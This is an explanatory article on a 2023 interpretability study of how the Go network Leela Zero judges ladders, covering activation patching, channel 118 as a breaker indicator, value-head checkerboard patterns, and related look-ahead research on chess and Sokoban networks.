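# How the Go Network Leela Zero Reads Ladders: The 2023 Interpretability Study

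## Before 2023: ladders in Go and the networks that misread them

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines the internal computations that Leela Zero, a neural network that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, uses to judge ladders. A ladder is a simple capturing sequence that human players learn as beginners. Du did the work during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She found that channel 118, a small part of the network near its input, is responsible for most of the judgement of whether a ladder will succeed.

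### The rules a ladder depends on

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

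An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can capture a group with one eye by filling that eye, but only after filling all the group's outside liberties. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass. Each side then scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White receives komi, a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second.

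### A ladder, move by move

The diagram shows a ladder on a 7-by-7 board. X marks Black's starting stones and O marks White's. Odd numbers are Black's moves and even numbers are White's.

```
7   .   .   .   .  11  14  15
6   .   .   .   7  10  12  13
5   .   .   3   6   8   9   .
4   .   X   2   4   5   .   .
3   .   X   O   1   .   .   .
2   .   .   X   .   .   .   .
1   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
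    A   B   C   D   E   F   G
```

White's stone at C3 has two liberties, C4 and D3. Black plays D3, which puts the stone in atari, and White runs to C4. The two white stones now have two liberties, C5 and D4. Black takes C5, and White has to run to D4. The pattern repeats, with each white move restoring two liberties and each black move removing one. Black has to pick the correct side every time. If Black played D4 instead of C5 at move 3, White would extend to C5, have three liberties and escape. If Black plays correctly, the staircase of stones reaches the corner, where White's move 14 gains no second liberty and Black captures eight stones with move 15. A White player who sees this coming gives up the stone at C3 and plays elsewhere.

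Now suppose a white stone already stands on F6. The first nine moves can go as before, but move 10 at E6 connects the fleeing stones to the stone on F6, and the enlarged group has three liberties, so Black can no longer give atari. Black's stones are also badly scattered, and White threatens to play F4, which would put the stones on E4 and F5 in atari at the same time. The stone on F6 is called a ladder breaker. More complicated breakers exist, but Du studied the simplest kind, a single defending stone on the ladder's future path.

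A ladder has almost no branching, since each side has one sensible move at each step, but it is hard to read because it is long. The Australian amateur xela, who posted a set of tests called *How LZ reads out ladders* on a Go forum, wrote that a corner-to-corner ladder on a full-size board takes about 60 moves to read out. Go programs look ahead with a tree search, in which a neural network suggests the moves worth trying. Facebook AI (2019) pointed out that this search is probabilistic, so it can miss a long forced sequence even when every correct move in it has a high probability. If the search picked the right move 95% of the time, it would get through 60 moves in a row only about 5% of the time.

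A network that judges the board without search has a different difficulty, because the outcome of a ladder can depend on one stone at the far end of the board, while each step of the network's computation combines only neighbouring points. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum discussion that MikeKyle opened, one player suggested that a network could guess a ladder's outcome by comparing the nearest stones along neighbouring diagonals, without playing it out. The same player thought this was probably close to the limit of what training could find, because several layers would have to pass the intermediate results along. Another said that human players mostly use a similar rule of thumb and don't read ladders out either, though a strong amateur in the thread replied that he had never heard of the rule.

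### Ladder errors from AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had two hand-made inputs for ladders, one for captures and one for escapes, so it did not have to learn them from scratch. DeepMind dropped these inputs from its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and received only the positions of the stones and the side to move. In their 2017 paper on that program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues called it surprising that ladders came only "much later in training", although they are among the first things humans learn. After 19 hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero already showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory.

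Open-source copies of AlphaGo Zero had the same problem. One of them, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, but Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that their network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. In some of the games against professionals, the program's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, and the researchers named ladders as one of the weaknesses behind such drops. They tested the program on 100 ladder positions and thought the network probably learned ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra step in a ladder's length.

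The best early evidence on Leela Zero is xela's comparison of seven networks from different stages of the project. In one test position White could start a ladder that worked, and in another the same ladder ran into a breaker. The table gives the probability that each network, before any search, assigned to starting the ladder. It also gives the program's choice on the broken ladder after its search had examined 2,000 positions (2,000 "visits").

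| Network | Layers | Ladder works | Ladder broken | Choice on the broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | avoids it |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | avoids it |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | avoids it |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | starts it |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | starts it |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | starts it |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | avoids it |

In the first six networks, the breaker made almost no difference to the initial probability. The smallest ones avoided the mistake through search. In the middle-sized ones, the search stopped too soon. Network 116, for example, followed the ladder part of the way, rated the position as 79% in White's favour and gave the line no further visits. Only the 40-layer network distinguished the two positions without search. This evidence is weak because there was only one position of each kind, and the two differed by several stones. Another player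 in the thread objected that the network might simply have learned to associate a black stone in the upper right with a failing ladder, and proposed moving the breaker one point at a time to see whether the output changed where it should.

Even the later networks could misread a ladder. A forum member, ez4u, took the working ladder and let Black answer with a distant stone that broke it. Leela Zero's network 266 chose a reply for White that did not repair the ladder. Only three of the search's 1.3 million visits went to Black's escape, because the network had given that move such a low probability. When ez4u played the escape by hand, the estimate of White's chances fell within 2,000 visits. KataGo, a newer open-source program, dealt with the same position in 252 visits.

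*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns from self-play but also receives facts about the board computed by ordinary code. These inputs mark the stones that a ladder can capture, on the current turn and the two before it, and the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Other inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and areas that are safe whatever the opponent does. When Wu removed all the game-specific inputs, along with two small optimisations for the end of the game, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. This experiment did not measure the effect of the ladder inputs alone.

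More search would not have been a full substitute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ladder errors are most common early in training and with little search, but still occur with thousands of visits per move. It says the hand-made input solved the problem in KataGo. The weakness remains a standard example in programs without such an input. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders first among the imperfections of self-taught programs.

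Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked inside two networks, ELF OpenGo's and a weaker one that had learned by imitating human games. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from a network's internal numbers. Four of the facts were visible patterns: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. The probes averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on these patterns in the two networks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ladders scored by far the lowest of the four.

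That result is weaker than it looks as evidence about ladder reading. Tomlin and colleagues labelled a point as a ladder move if playing there would take a group from one liberty to exactly two, whether or not the ladder would work. So the probes tested for the start of a ladder, not its outcome. A probe also finds only a correlation, so it can detect information that the network may not use.

### Leela Zero and the choice to study it

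The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero in October 2017 as an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers supplied the computing power for its training until the project ended in 2021. The largest version has 47 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its input is 18 planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the current player's stones at the last eight time steps, eight mark the opponent's, and two show whose turn it is.

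After an initial processing step, the data pass through 40 layers, also known as residual blocks. Each layer passes 256 channels, which are board-sized grids of numbers, to the next. It computes a correction, adds it to what it received, and sets any negative results to zero. Two successive filters in each layer combine each point with its immediate neighbours, so information can move at most two points per layer in each direction. After the last layer, the policy head gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every intersection plus the pass. The value head gives one number between −1 and +1, where +1 means the current player is expected to win.

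AlphaGo Zero had a single plane for the side to move, filled with ones for Black and zeros for White. The filters treat everything beyond the edge as zero, so the network could detect the edge of the board from a plane of ones but not from a plane of zeros, which gave Black a slight advantage. Leela Zero added a second plane, which removed this advantage. David Wu, KataGo's author, pointed out in a comment on Du's post that the two planes also indicate whether the current player receives komi. Silver and colleagues had included the original plane for that reason, since komi cannot be seen on the board.

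Training adjusts the network to lower an error of this form, leaving aside a penalty on large parameters:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of a self-play game, +1 or −1, and v is the value head's prediction of it. The sum runs over all moves a, where p(a) is the policy head's probability for the move and π(a) is the tree search's probability, based on how many visits the move received. In Leela Zero's training, the search used up to 1,600 visits per move. The policy head thus learns to predict in a single pass what the search finds by exploring, but it only partly succeeds. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the games.

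This training target was one of Du's main reasons for taking up Go. Most earlier interpretability work was on networks that learn from human text or labelled images, and little was known about what a network learns when it is trained to imitate a search. It might run some kind of search internally, or it might rely on shortcuts. Size was another reason, since Leela Zero has well under half the parameters of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose internals researchers had already begun to study.

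KataGo was stronger and still in development, but its network receives "moving here catches opponent in ladder" as an input, which leaves it little to work out about ladders. Leela Zero has no such input and can still judge at least simple ladders, so it must compute this internally. Du studied the network alone, without tree search. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen, who also taught Du Go, suggested using ladders, and Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, two residents of Redwood's REMIX programme, contributed to the ladder experiments.

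### Activation patching

Du modelled the project on a study by Wang and colleagues of indirect object identification in GPT-2. When a sentence says that John and Mary went to the store and stops at "Mary gave an apple to", GPT-2 continues with "John" much more often than with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this narrow behaviour to a specific set of components. Du looked for an equally narrow task in Go and adopted the study's main tool, activation patching, which Vig and colleagues had earlier introduced for language models.

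Suppose a small network takes a weather report as input and outputs the probability that a person should carry an umbrella. It gives 90% for a rainy report and 10% for a sunny one. A researcher runs the network on the sunny report but, halfway through, overwrites one internal number with its value from the rainy report. If the output stays at 10%, the internal number plays no part in the difference. If the output rises to 74%, the replacement has reproduced 64 of the 80 percentage points between the two reports, a recovery of 80%. Unlike a probe, this test changes the computation and measures the effect on the output. In the ladder study, the two inputs are a board without a ladder breaker and a matching board with one.

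## March 2023: how Leela Zero stores moves, passes and its winning chances

Before it turns to ladders, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes where Leela Zero stores its estimates of how good each move is, how good it is to pass, and who is likely to win. Du found this by applying the policy head to the network's intermediate results and by reading the weights of both heads, the fixed numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs.

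### The policy head applied after every layer

The first method is a version of the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for GPT-2. The last step of GPT-2 turns its internal numbers into a score, or logit, for every possible next word, and then turns the scores into probabilities. When nostalgebraist applied this step to numbers from the middle of the network, the probabilities were already fairly close to the final ones. The usual explanation is that each layer only adds a correction to what it receives, so the numbers keep roughly the same format as the network refines a rough first prediction.

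Leela Zero's layers add corrections too, but GPT-2 has no step that sets negative results to zero after each one, so the method might have failed on Leela Zero. Du took the 256 channels after each of the 40 layers and fed them straight into the policy head. She compared the resulting policy with the final one by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

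D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

Here p is the final policy, q is the policy read from a middle layer, and the sum runs over all moves a. The divergence is zero if p and q are the same for every move, and it grows when q gives a low probability to moves that have a high probability under p. If there are only two moves and the final policy gives them 80% and 20%, a middle layer that gives each 50% has a divergence of 0.19 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives them 10% and 90% has a divergence of 1.36.

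On the two boards that Du shows, the outline of the position is recognisable even at layer 0. By layer 10, the highest-scoring points are roughly the most likely moves in the final policy, but the output is still noisy and becomes close to the final policy only after layer 30. To measure the overall trend, Du averaged the KL divergence over 50 random boards from real games.

The policy head can only work on a middle layer if that layer stores information where the head reads it. The result therefore implies that information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point, and that a channel mostly keeps its role from one layer to the next. For example, some of Leela Zero's channels carry the positions of one player's stones through the whole network. Training does not require this stability, since a network could also scramble the information and restore it at the end. The stability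 makes it possible to follow a single channel across several layers, as Du later did with channel 118.

Some channels are exceptions because they change their role partway through the network. A layer can clear a channel by adding large negative numbers to it, because the network then sets the results to zero. Later layers can use the empty channel for something else. Other channels are displaced, so the information about each point sits one row below it.

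### The policy head and the pass move

The channels are displaced because of the policy head, which is simple enough to read directly. Its first step combines the 256 channels at each point into two numbers, using the same weights at every point and no information from neighbouring points. This produces two board-sized grids, feature 0 and feature 1. The second step computes each of the 362 scores as a weighted sum of all 722 numbers in the two grids.

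In principle, the score of a move could depend on any of those 722 numbers. Du found that the second step does almost nothing except add the two grids together, after moving one of them back into place. With rows counted from the top, the score of the move in column i and row j is approximately

s(i, j) ≈ a · f₁(i, j) + b · f₀(i, j + 1)

where f₀ and f₁ are the two features and a and b are constants. Both features already look like the final policy, but feature 0 sits one row too low. It has an extra row at the top and no room for the board's bottom row.

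The network stores information about passing in the extra row, because a pass has no point of its own on the board and its merit depends on the whole position. The weights for the pass score are mainly on the top row of feature 0. The rest of that feature is shifted down, so moves on the board's top line do not interfere with the pass information.

The weights of the first step show which channels the two features come from. The largest positive contribution to feature 1 comes from channel 166, and the largest to feature 0 comes from channel 24, which is already shifted down by a row. In general, the channels with positive weights highlight the best moves and those with negative weights mark illegal ones. Channel 166 is related to the policy even at layer 0, since it is active only on empty points there.

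Du also compared channel 166 with the final policy at every layer, treating its numbers as scores. Doubling every score concentrates a policy much more on its top moves without changing the order of the moves, so she fitted one multiplier per layer, choosing the value that gave the lowest KL divergence over 50 boards. As a control, she did the same with the average of all channels, to show that the multiplier alone did not account for channel 166's resemblance to the policy.

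The weights show that feature 1 contributes weakly to the pass score and that, for no obvious reason, its third row from the bottom contributes the most. Because feature 1 resembles the policy, a position whose best moves lie on that row should make the network more likely to pass. To test this, Du made up such a position and compared it with three rotated versions, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. Ordinary moves had essentially the same probabilities on all four boards, but the pass probability was two to three times as high on the original board. If passing is unlikely to begin with, this corresponds to an increase of about 0.7 to 1.1 in the pass score.

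This is good evidence that Du had read the policy head correctly. The effect is a small mistake by the network, since a perfect player would treat the four boards alike, and it would be hard to discover just by watching the network play. However, the boards were artificial, and the test concerned the weak contribution of feature 1, not the top row of feature 0. The claim about the top row rests on the weights, which are a firm basis because they determine how the network calculates the pass score.

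The policy head's weights don't show how the earlier layers work out whether passing is a good idea, or how the answer gets to the top edge. Information travels two points per layer, so it needs about nine layers to get there from the bottom row. Du reasoned that the edges are a sensible place to store this information because they are used less in play than the rest of the board. But the corners are used even less, and she could not say why the network doesn't store it there. She often saw activity along the other edges too, and suspected that some of it was related to the value prediction. One reader suggested giving a similar network extra space outside the board, which might make it easier to interpret because it would no longer have to compress the position to make room.

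### Checkerboards in the value head

The value head compresses the position further. It first combines the 256 channels into a single number at each point, which gives one 19-by-19 grid that Du called the value board. From this grid it computes 256 value features, each a weighted sum over the points. A weighted sum of the features then gives one number, and the tanh function squeezes that number into the range from −1 to +1 without changing its sign:

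v = tanh(Σ wₖ fₖ)

Du worked backwards from the output. Only 55 of the 256 features have any real effect. Six have positive weights and count in favour of the player to move, while 49 have negative weights and count against. The other 201 weights are each smaller than one ten-millionth.

She then mapped the points from which these 55 features draw information, and every map had a checkerboard pattern. The positive features' pattern is offset by one column from that of the negative features. If the Go board were coloured like a chessboard, evidence favouring the player to move would lie mostly on the white squares and evidence against that player mostly on the black ones. This explained the checkerboards Du had often noticed in the network's activity. The value board draws on the channels more evenly than the policy head's two features do.

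Checkerboard patterns are a common problem in image networks, especially those that generate pictures. In 2016, Odena and colleagues traced them to strided convolutions, in which a filter moves two or more points at a time and so covers some points more often than others. Researchers had also linked some less regular patterns to pooling, which merges neighbouring points into one. Leela Zero uses neither strided convolutions nor pooling in its layers or heads. Its filters move one point at a time, and its grids stay at 19 by 19 until the heads produce their final numbers. As far as Du knew, nobody had seen checkerboards in such a network before. The study does not explain how they arise or why the network came to use them during training.

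It also leaves open what the value estimate is based on. Near the end of a game, the estimate should depend on how much territory each player has, but Du listed whether the network calculates this as an open question. In another comment on Du's post, Wu wrote that it almost certainly calculates something close to territory, perhaps adjusted for uncertainty. He had once looked inside a smaller network he had trained only to predict human players' next moves. One of its internal grids looked to a Go player like a map of the areas each side would end up owning, although the training had never included the result or the score. Wu thought this helped explain why AlphaGo Zero improved so much when DeepMind used one network for both moves and values, since learning to predict moves already produces much of what a value estimate needs.

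In a territory map, the number at each point describes that point, while the numbers in the checkerboard together describe the whole game. Leela Zero could have both, with a map in its middle layers that later layers convert into the pattern the value head uses. Wu's example makes this plausible but does not prove it, because he judged the map by eye and his network had a somewhat different design, with a layer that pooled information from the entire board.

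### Whether chess networks refine their moves gradually

Later studies have applied the logit lens to chess, with mixed evidence for gradual refinement. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained by the same general method as Leela Zero. Their version is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 15 layers numbered from 0. It rescales its numbers after every correction, so they could not feed a layer's output straight to the policy head. For each layer they studied, they kept the rescaling but set the corrections from all later layers to zero.

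The researchers had the policies from the different layers play each other without search, with each policy always choosing its top move. The policy read directly from the input had an Elo rating of 354. The rating reached 1,004 after layer 5 and only 1,121 after layer 11, then climbed to 2,264 for the full network. It rose after every layer except layer 6, where it fell by one point.

Although this improvement was steady, the network's move preferences changed unevenly from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking using Kendall's τ, which is +1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the typical position, τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, where it rose sharply. In GPT-2, by contrast, it rose almost in a straight line. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the middle layers often produced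 the right move but later layers replaced it, and the network's final answer was wrong on some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved. In a later version of the paper, the researchers reported the same failures in other Leela Chess Zero networks and suggested that a learned preference for safe moves can override a correct solution.

In both games, the policy settles late, after layer 30 of 40 in Go and around layer 12 of 15 in chess. Du's results do not show whether Leela Zero also finds good moves and then drops them, since an average over 50 boards can fall smoothly even if individual moves rise and fall. Sandmann and colleagues pointed out that the contrast with language models could come from the network's unusual rescaling, or from chess positions having far fewer possible moves than a language model has possible words.

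The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form the policy head reads, as Litman (2026) notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Leela Zero's early layers may therefore contain more about the best move than their outputs suggest. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input, so its skill can be changed without changing its weights. The test moves were forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2,500, the fork's score generally passed 75% of its final value in a later layer. Switching off parts of the network one at a time also showed that the parts that mattered for the fork were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper at higher settings. The layer at which a move emerges can therefore vary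 even when the weights and the position stay the same.

Chess networks also seem to keep information about a move near the squares it concerns. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied another version of Leela Chess Zero. They trained simpler substitutes for its components, with only a few of many features active at once, then weakened individual features and measured the effect on the probability of a move. Across the network's layers, the important information gathered on the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to. This matches the design of the policy head, which calculates a move's score from those two squares.

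The same study found that the winning chances were stored differently. In the last layer, Lin and colleagues identified one feature that tends to be active on every square when the player to move is clearly winning, and another that does the same when that player is clearly losing. Neither feature showed any sign of the alternating pattern. This may be partly because the value heads differ in size. Leela Zero's has one number per point, whereas the value head in the network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has 32 per square, enough to hold evidence for both sides in the same place.

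## March 2023: the ladder experiments, and whether the network looks ahead

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* looks for the parts of Leela Zero that distinguish a working ladder from a broken one. Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each showing the same ladder with and without a breaker. Black always attacks and moves next, and the ladder always runs from the upper right to the lower left. Du varied the positions of the ladder and the single white stone that breaks it, but used only two starting lengths for the ladder.

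For each board, Du recorded the logarithm of the probability that the policy head gives to the ladder move, the move that continues the ladder for Black. The mean was −0.925 without a breaker, which corresponds to a probability of 39.7%, and −3.375 with one, or 3.4%. Because she averaged logarithms, a fall from 80% to 40% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%.

These boards partly answer a forum member's objection to xela's test, that the network might have learned to associate a stone in one particular corner with a failing ladder. Du moved the breaker around, and the network still told the boards apart on average. Boards with a stone just beside the ladder's path, where it would not help White, would show how precisely the network locates a breaker, but her dataset has none.

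### How Du measured recovery

In each experiment, Du patched numbers from a board with a breaker into the network's run on the matching board without one. She calculated the recovery from log probabilities:

recovery = (ℓ(patched) − ℓ(no breaker)) / (ℓ(breaker) − ℓ(no breaker))

Here ℓ is the log probability of the ladder move.

Du reported a highest recovery of 79.9% for a single channel. The log probability of the ladder move differs by 2.45 on average between the two kinds of board, and 79.9% of that is 1.96, so the patch lowers the log probability from −0.925 to about −2.88. The probability of the move falls from 39.7% to 5.6%. Measured in percentage points, as in the umbrella example, the same change would be a recovery of 94%, so the recovery figure depends on the scale.

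### From the whole network to channel 118

Du first patched each of the 256 channels in turn, at every layer. Thirteen had an effect of less than 0.1%, and another 91 had an effect between 0.1% and 1%. She took this to mean that much of the network plays no part in judging ladders. But the other 152 channels, more than half, had larger effects, so the results were not yet evidence of a small mechanism.

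Her next method was path patching, which replaces only the information that flows along a chosen route through the network. It works best if the output is a sum of contributions from different routes, and Leela Zero does not quite have this form because every layer sets negative results to zero. Du therefore rewrote each layer's calculation without changing its result. If x is a number that enters a layer and f(x) is the layer's correction, the layer passes on max(0, x + f(x)). She defined a new correction

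g(x) = max(0, x + f(x)) − x

so that the layer passes on exactly x + g(x). If x is 3 and f(x) is 2, the result is 5 and g(x) is also 2. If f(x) is −5, the sum is negative, the result is 0 and g(x) is −3. The two corrections differ only where the network sets a number to zero.

In a network of three such layers, information can pass through each layer's correction or skip it, which gives eight routes. Ordinary patching of the first layer affects all four routes that use its correction. Path patching can change just one of them, such as the route through only the first and third corrections. Leela Zero's 40 layers allow more than a trillion routes, so Du measured them in groups.

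She began with the direct effect of each layer, meaning its effect on the output when no later layer can respond to the change. This effect was almost zero before layer 10 and grew towards the end of the network, although layers 17 and 24 seemed to contribute nothing. Some late layers made the network less confident in the ladder move when there was no breaker. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2, possibly because such parts keep a network from becoming overconfident, but Du left this explanation open.

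The early layers mattered indirectly. Du patched the connection between every pair of layers and let all later layers respond. The first five or so layers now had a very large effect, which suggests that they calculate features the rest of the network uses.

A complete map of the mechanism would have required choosing among 10,240 combinations of layer and channel (40 × 256), compared with 156 components in the GPT-2 study. Du thought a full search would take too much computation and produce a map too large to be informative, so she looked for a single early channel that carried the network's judgement of the ladder. Because channels mostly keep the same role from layer to layer, she could patch the same channel in layers 0 to 4 at once.

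Channel 118 had by far the largest effect, and Du called it the breaker indicator. The table converts her recoveries into probabilities of the ladder move, starting from the average board without a breaker.

| Numbers taken from the breaker board | Recovery | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.925 | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | −1.31 | 27.0% |
| 154 layer–channel pairs that feed channel 118 | 31.5% | −1.70 | 18.3% |
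| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | −3.375 | 3.4% |

The patch to channel 118 changes 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, about one in 2,000 of the numbers passed between layers. This is strong evidence that most of the information about the breaker passes through one bottleneck early in the network, even though many later parts use that information.

Du had less success explaining how the network produces the signal. By tracing routes backwards, she identified 154 layer–channel pairs that contribute to it: 41 in layer 0, 58 in layer 1, 37 in layer 2 and 18 in layer 3. Together they gave a recovery of 31.5%, about two fifths of the channel's full effect. The list includes 15% of the pairs in those four layers but leaves most of the effect unexplained, and it does not show what rule the network applies to the stones.

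### How far information can travel in five layers

A breaker cannot affect the ladder move until information about it reaches that part of the board, and this information travels at most two points per layer. A diagonal step counts as one point because information can move sideways and vertically at once. On the board that Du shows, the breaker is about eight points from the ladder move, so its effect takes at least four layers to get there. Channel 118 already looks very different on the boards with and without the breaker by layer 4 (the fifth layer), so the network registers the breaker almost as early as it can.

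The same limit applies to convolutional chess networks, which also combine only neighbouring squares. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern in AlphaZero's activity that seemed to show where pieces could move diagonally. In the first layer, the pattern covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves required further layers.

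In Leela Zero, five layers cover only about ten points. If a breaker is farther away, channel 118 cannot bring its effect to the ladder by layer 4. The network would have to finish evaluating the ladder in later layers, perhaps in the same channel or elsewhere. Du's 79.9% is an average over breaker positions, so it does not show how the recovery changes with distance.

### Limits of the ladder findings

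Channel 118 helps the network judge ladders but does not detect them. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activity stayed almost the same. Some other part of the network must recognise that a ladder has started. Channel 118 seems to record something about the stones on a diagonal, whether or not a ladder makes them important.

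It also works for only one of the four ladder directions. Leela Zero's design doesn't build in the symmetry between these directions, which are equivalent under the rules of Go, so the network has to learn a mechanism for each in training. Image networks similarly learn separate detectors for dogs' heads at different angles. Bashkansky and Hayman found that each of the other three directions appears to have its own early breaker indicator with a large effect, but Du gives no figures for them.

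The two starting lengths are a more serious restriction. Du chose them because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. She suspected that long ladders are rare in its training games, since good players seldom play them out. The 79.9% figure therefore describes the mechanism where it works well. It may not explain the errors on other lengths, which matter more for understanding why Go programs misread ladders.

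The recovery measure can also be misleading. One reader pointed out that a recovery of 100% would not prove that a component is the only relevant one, because positive effects can add up to more than 100% if some components push the output the other way. The reader doubted that large positive and large negative effects would occur together, but Du found late layers with opposite effects. It is safer to read the 79.9% as the result of one intervention than as channel 118's share of the total effect.

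Another reader asked Du to share her code because loading the network into standard research software looked difficult. The request apparently got no answer in the discussion. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the ladder experiments. The network is public, so others could repeat the work, but they would have to rebuild the boards and patching tools from the description.

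### Du's case against internal search

Du wanted to find out whether Leela Zero runs a search internally. A few channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but she found they had no causal effect on the judgement. She concluded from this, and from how early the judgement forms, that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search.

The pace of a ladder supports her view. A ladder takes four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally, so a breaker eight points away is about 32 moves ahead. The five layers up to layer 4 contain ten filters, so if the network worked out one move per filter, it would get less than a third of the way to the breaker by layer 4. A signal that spreads along the diagonal can cover the whole distance by then. The result also fits the finding by Tomlin and colleagues that Go networks represent visible patterns mainly in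 their early layers.

A network can look ahead without searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) uses "look-ahead" for considering future moves along a single line of play and "search" for comparing several lines. Ladders have almost no branching, so a network that followed a whole ladder move by move would not be searching in this sense. For ladders, the question is whether the network represents the future moves and uses them.

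### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero looks ahead in some positions. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller version did not. They studied the player's first move in each puzzle, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they called the third move.

They patched one square at a time, using boards with a small change that affected the strong network much more than the weak one. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an effect on the first move equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. This was more than three times the average effect of the most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered one.

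The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They set this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

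Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects weakened with distance, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, which is closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues had shown. But the mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The connection that carries information back was most important when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and it worked better for checkmates. Cruz could not tell whether this was "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

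Look-ahead can also be present when the network gives the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a revised version of their chess study, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. The future moves still had a causal effect on the probability of the correct move, though a somewhat smaller one. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

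This calls for caution about the channels in Leela Zero that seemed to play out the ladder, since a network can calculate something that does not determine its final choice. But in the chess puzzles, patching still revealed an influence on the correct move. Du found no such influence, so her result remains good evidence against look-ahead in the ladders she tested.

The two networks had similar training but have different designs. Leela Chess Zero is a transformer, so any square can receive information from any other within one layer, and the network can connect two distant future moves much more quickly than Leela Zero can. The chess puzzles also differ from ladders. The correct first move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice whose purpose becomes clear only later, whereas a ladder breaker is visible from the start, and a rule about stones on a diagonal can find it.

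Ladders may still be a fair place to look for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose positions that a weaker network gets wrong, and similarly, in xela's test only the 40-layer network distinguished the broken ladder from the working one without search. If the largest Leela Zero network had gained this ability by following future moves, Du's experiments had a reasonable chance of detecting that look-ahead.

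### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

Research on Sokoban offers a closer comparison in design. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a grid onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a convolutional network that learned by trial and error rather than by imitating a search. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

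The researchers trained a probe to predict the direction in which a box would later leave each square. It predicted over 90% of the box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the internal numbers to alter this plan, the network's behaviour changed to match in 49% of cases, or in 82% if success with any alternative direction counted. Around the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues found a similar plan with causal effects in the same type of network (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They suggested that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

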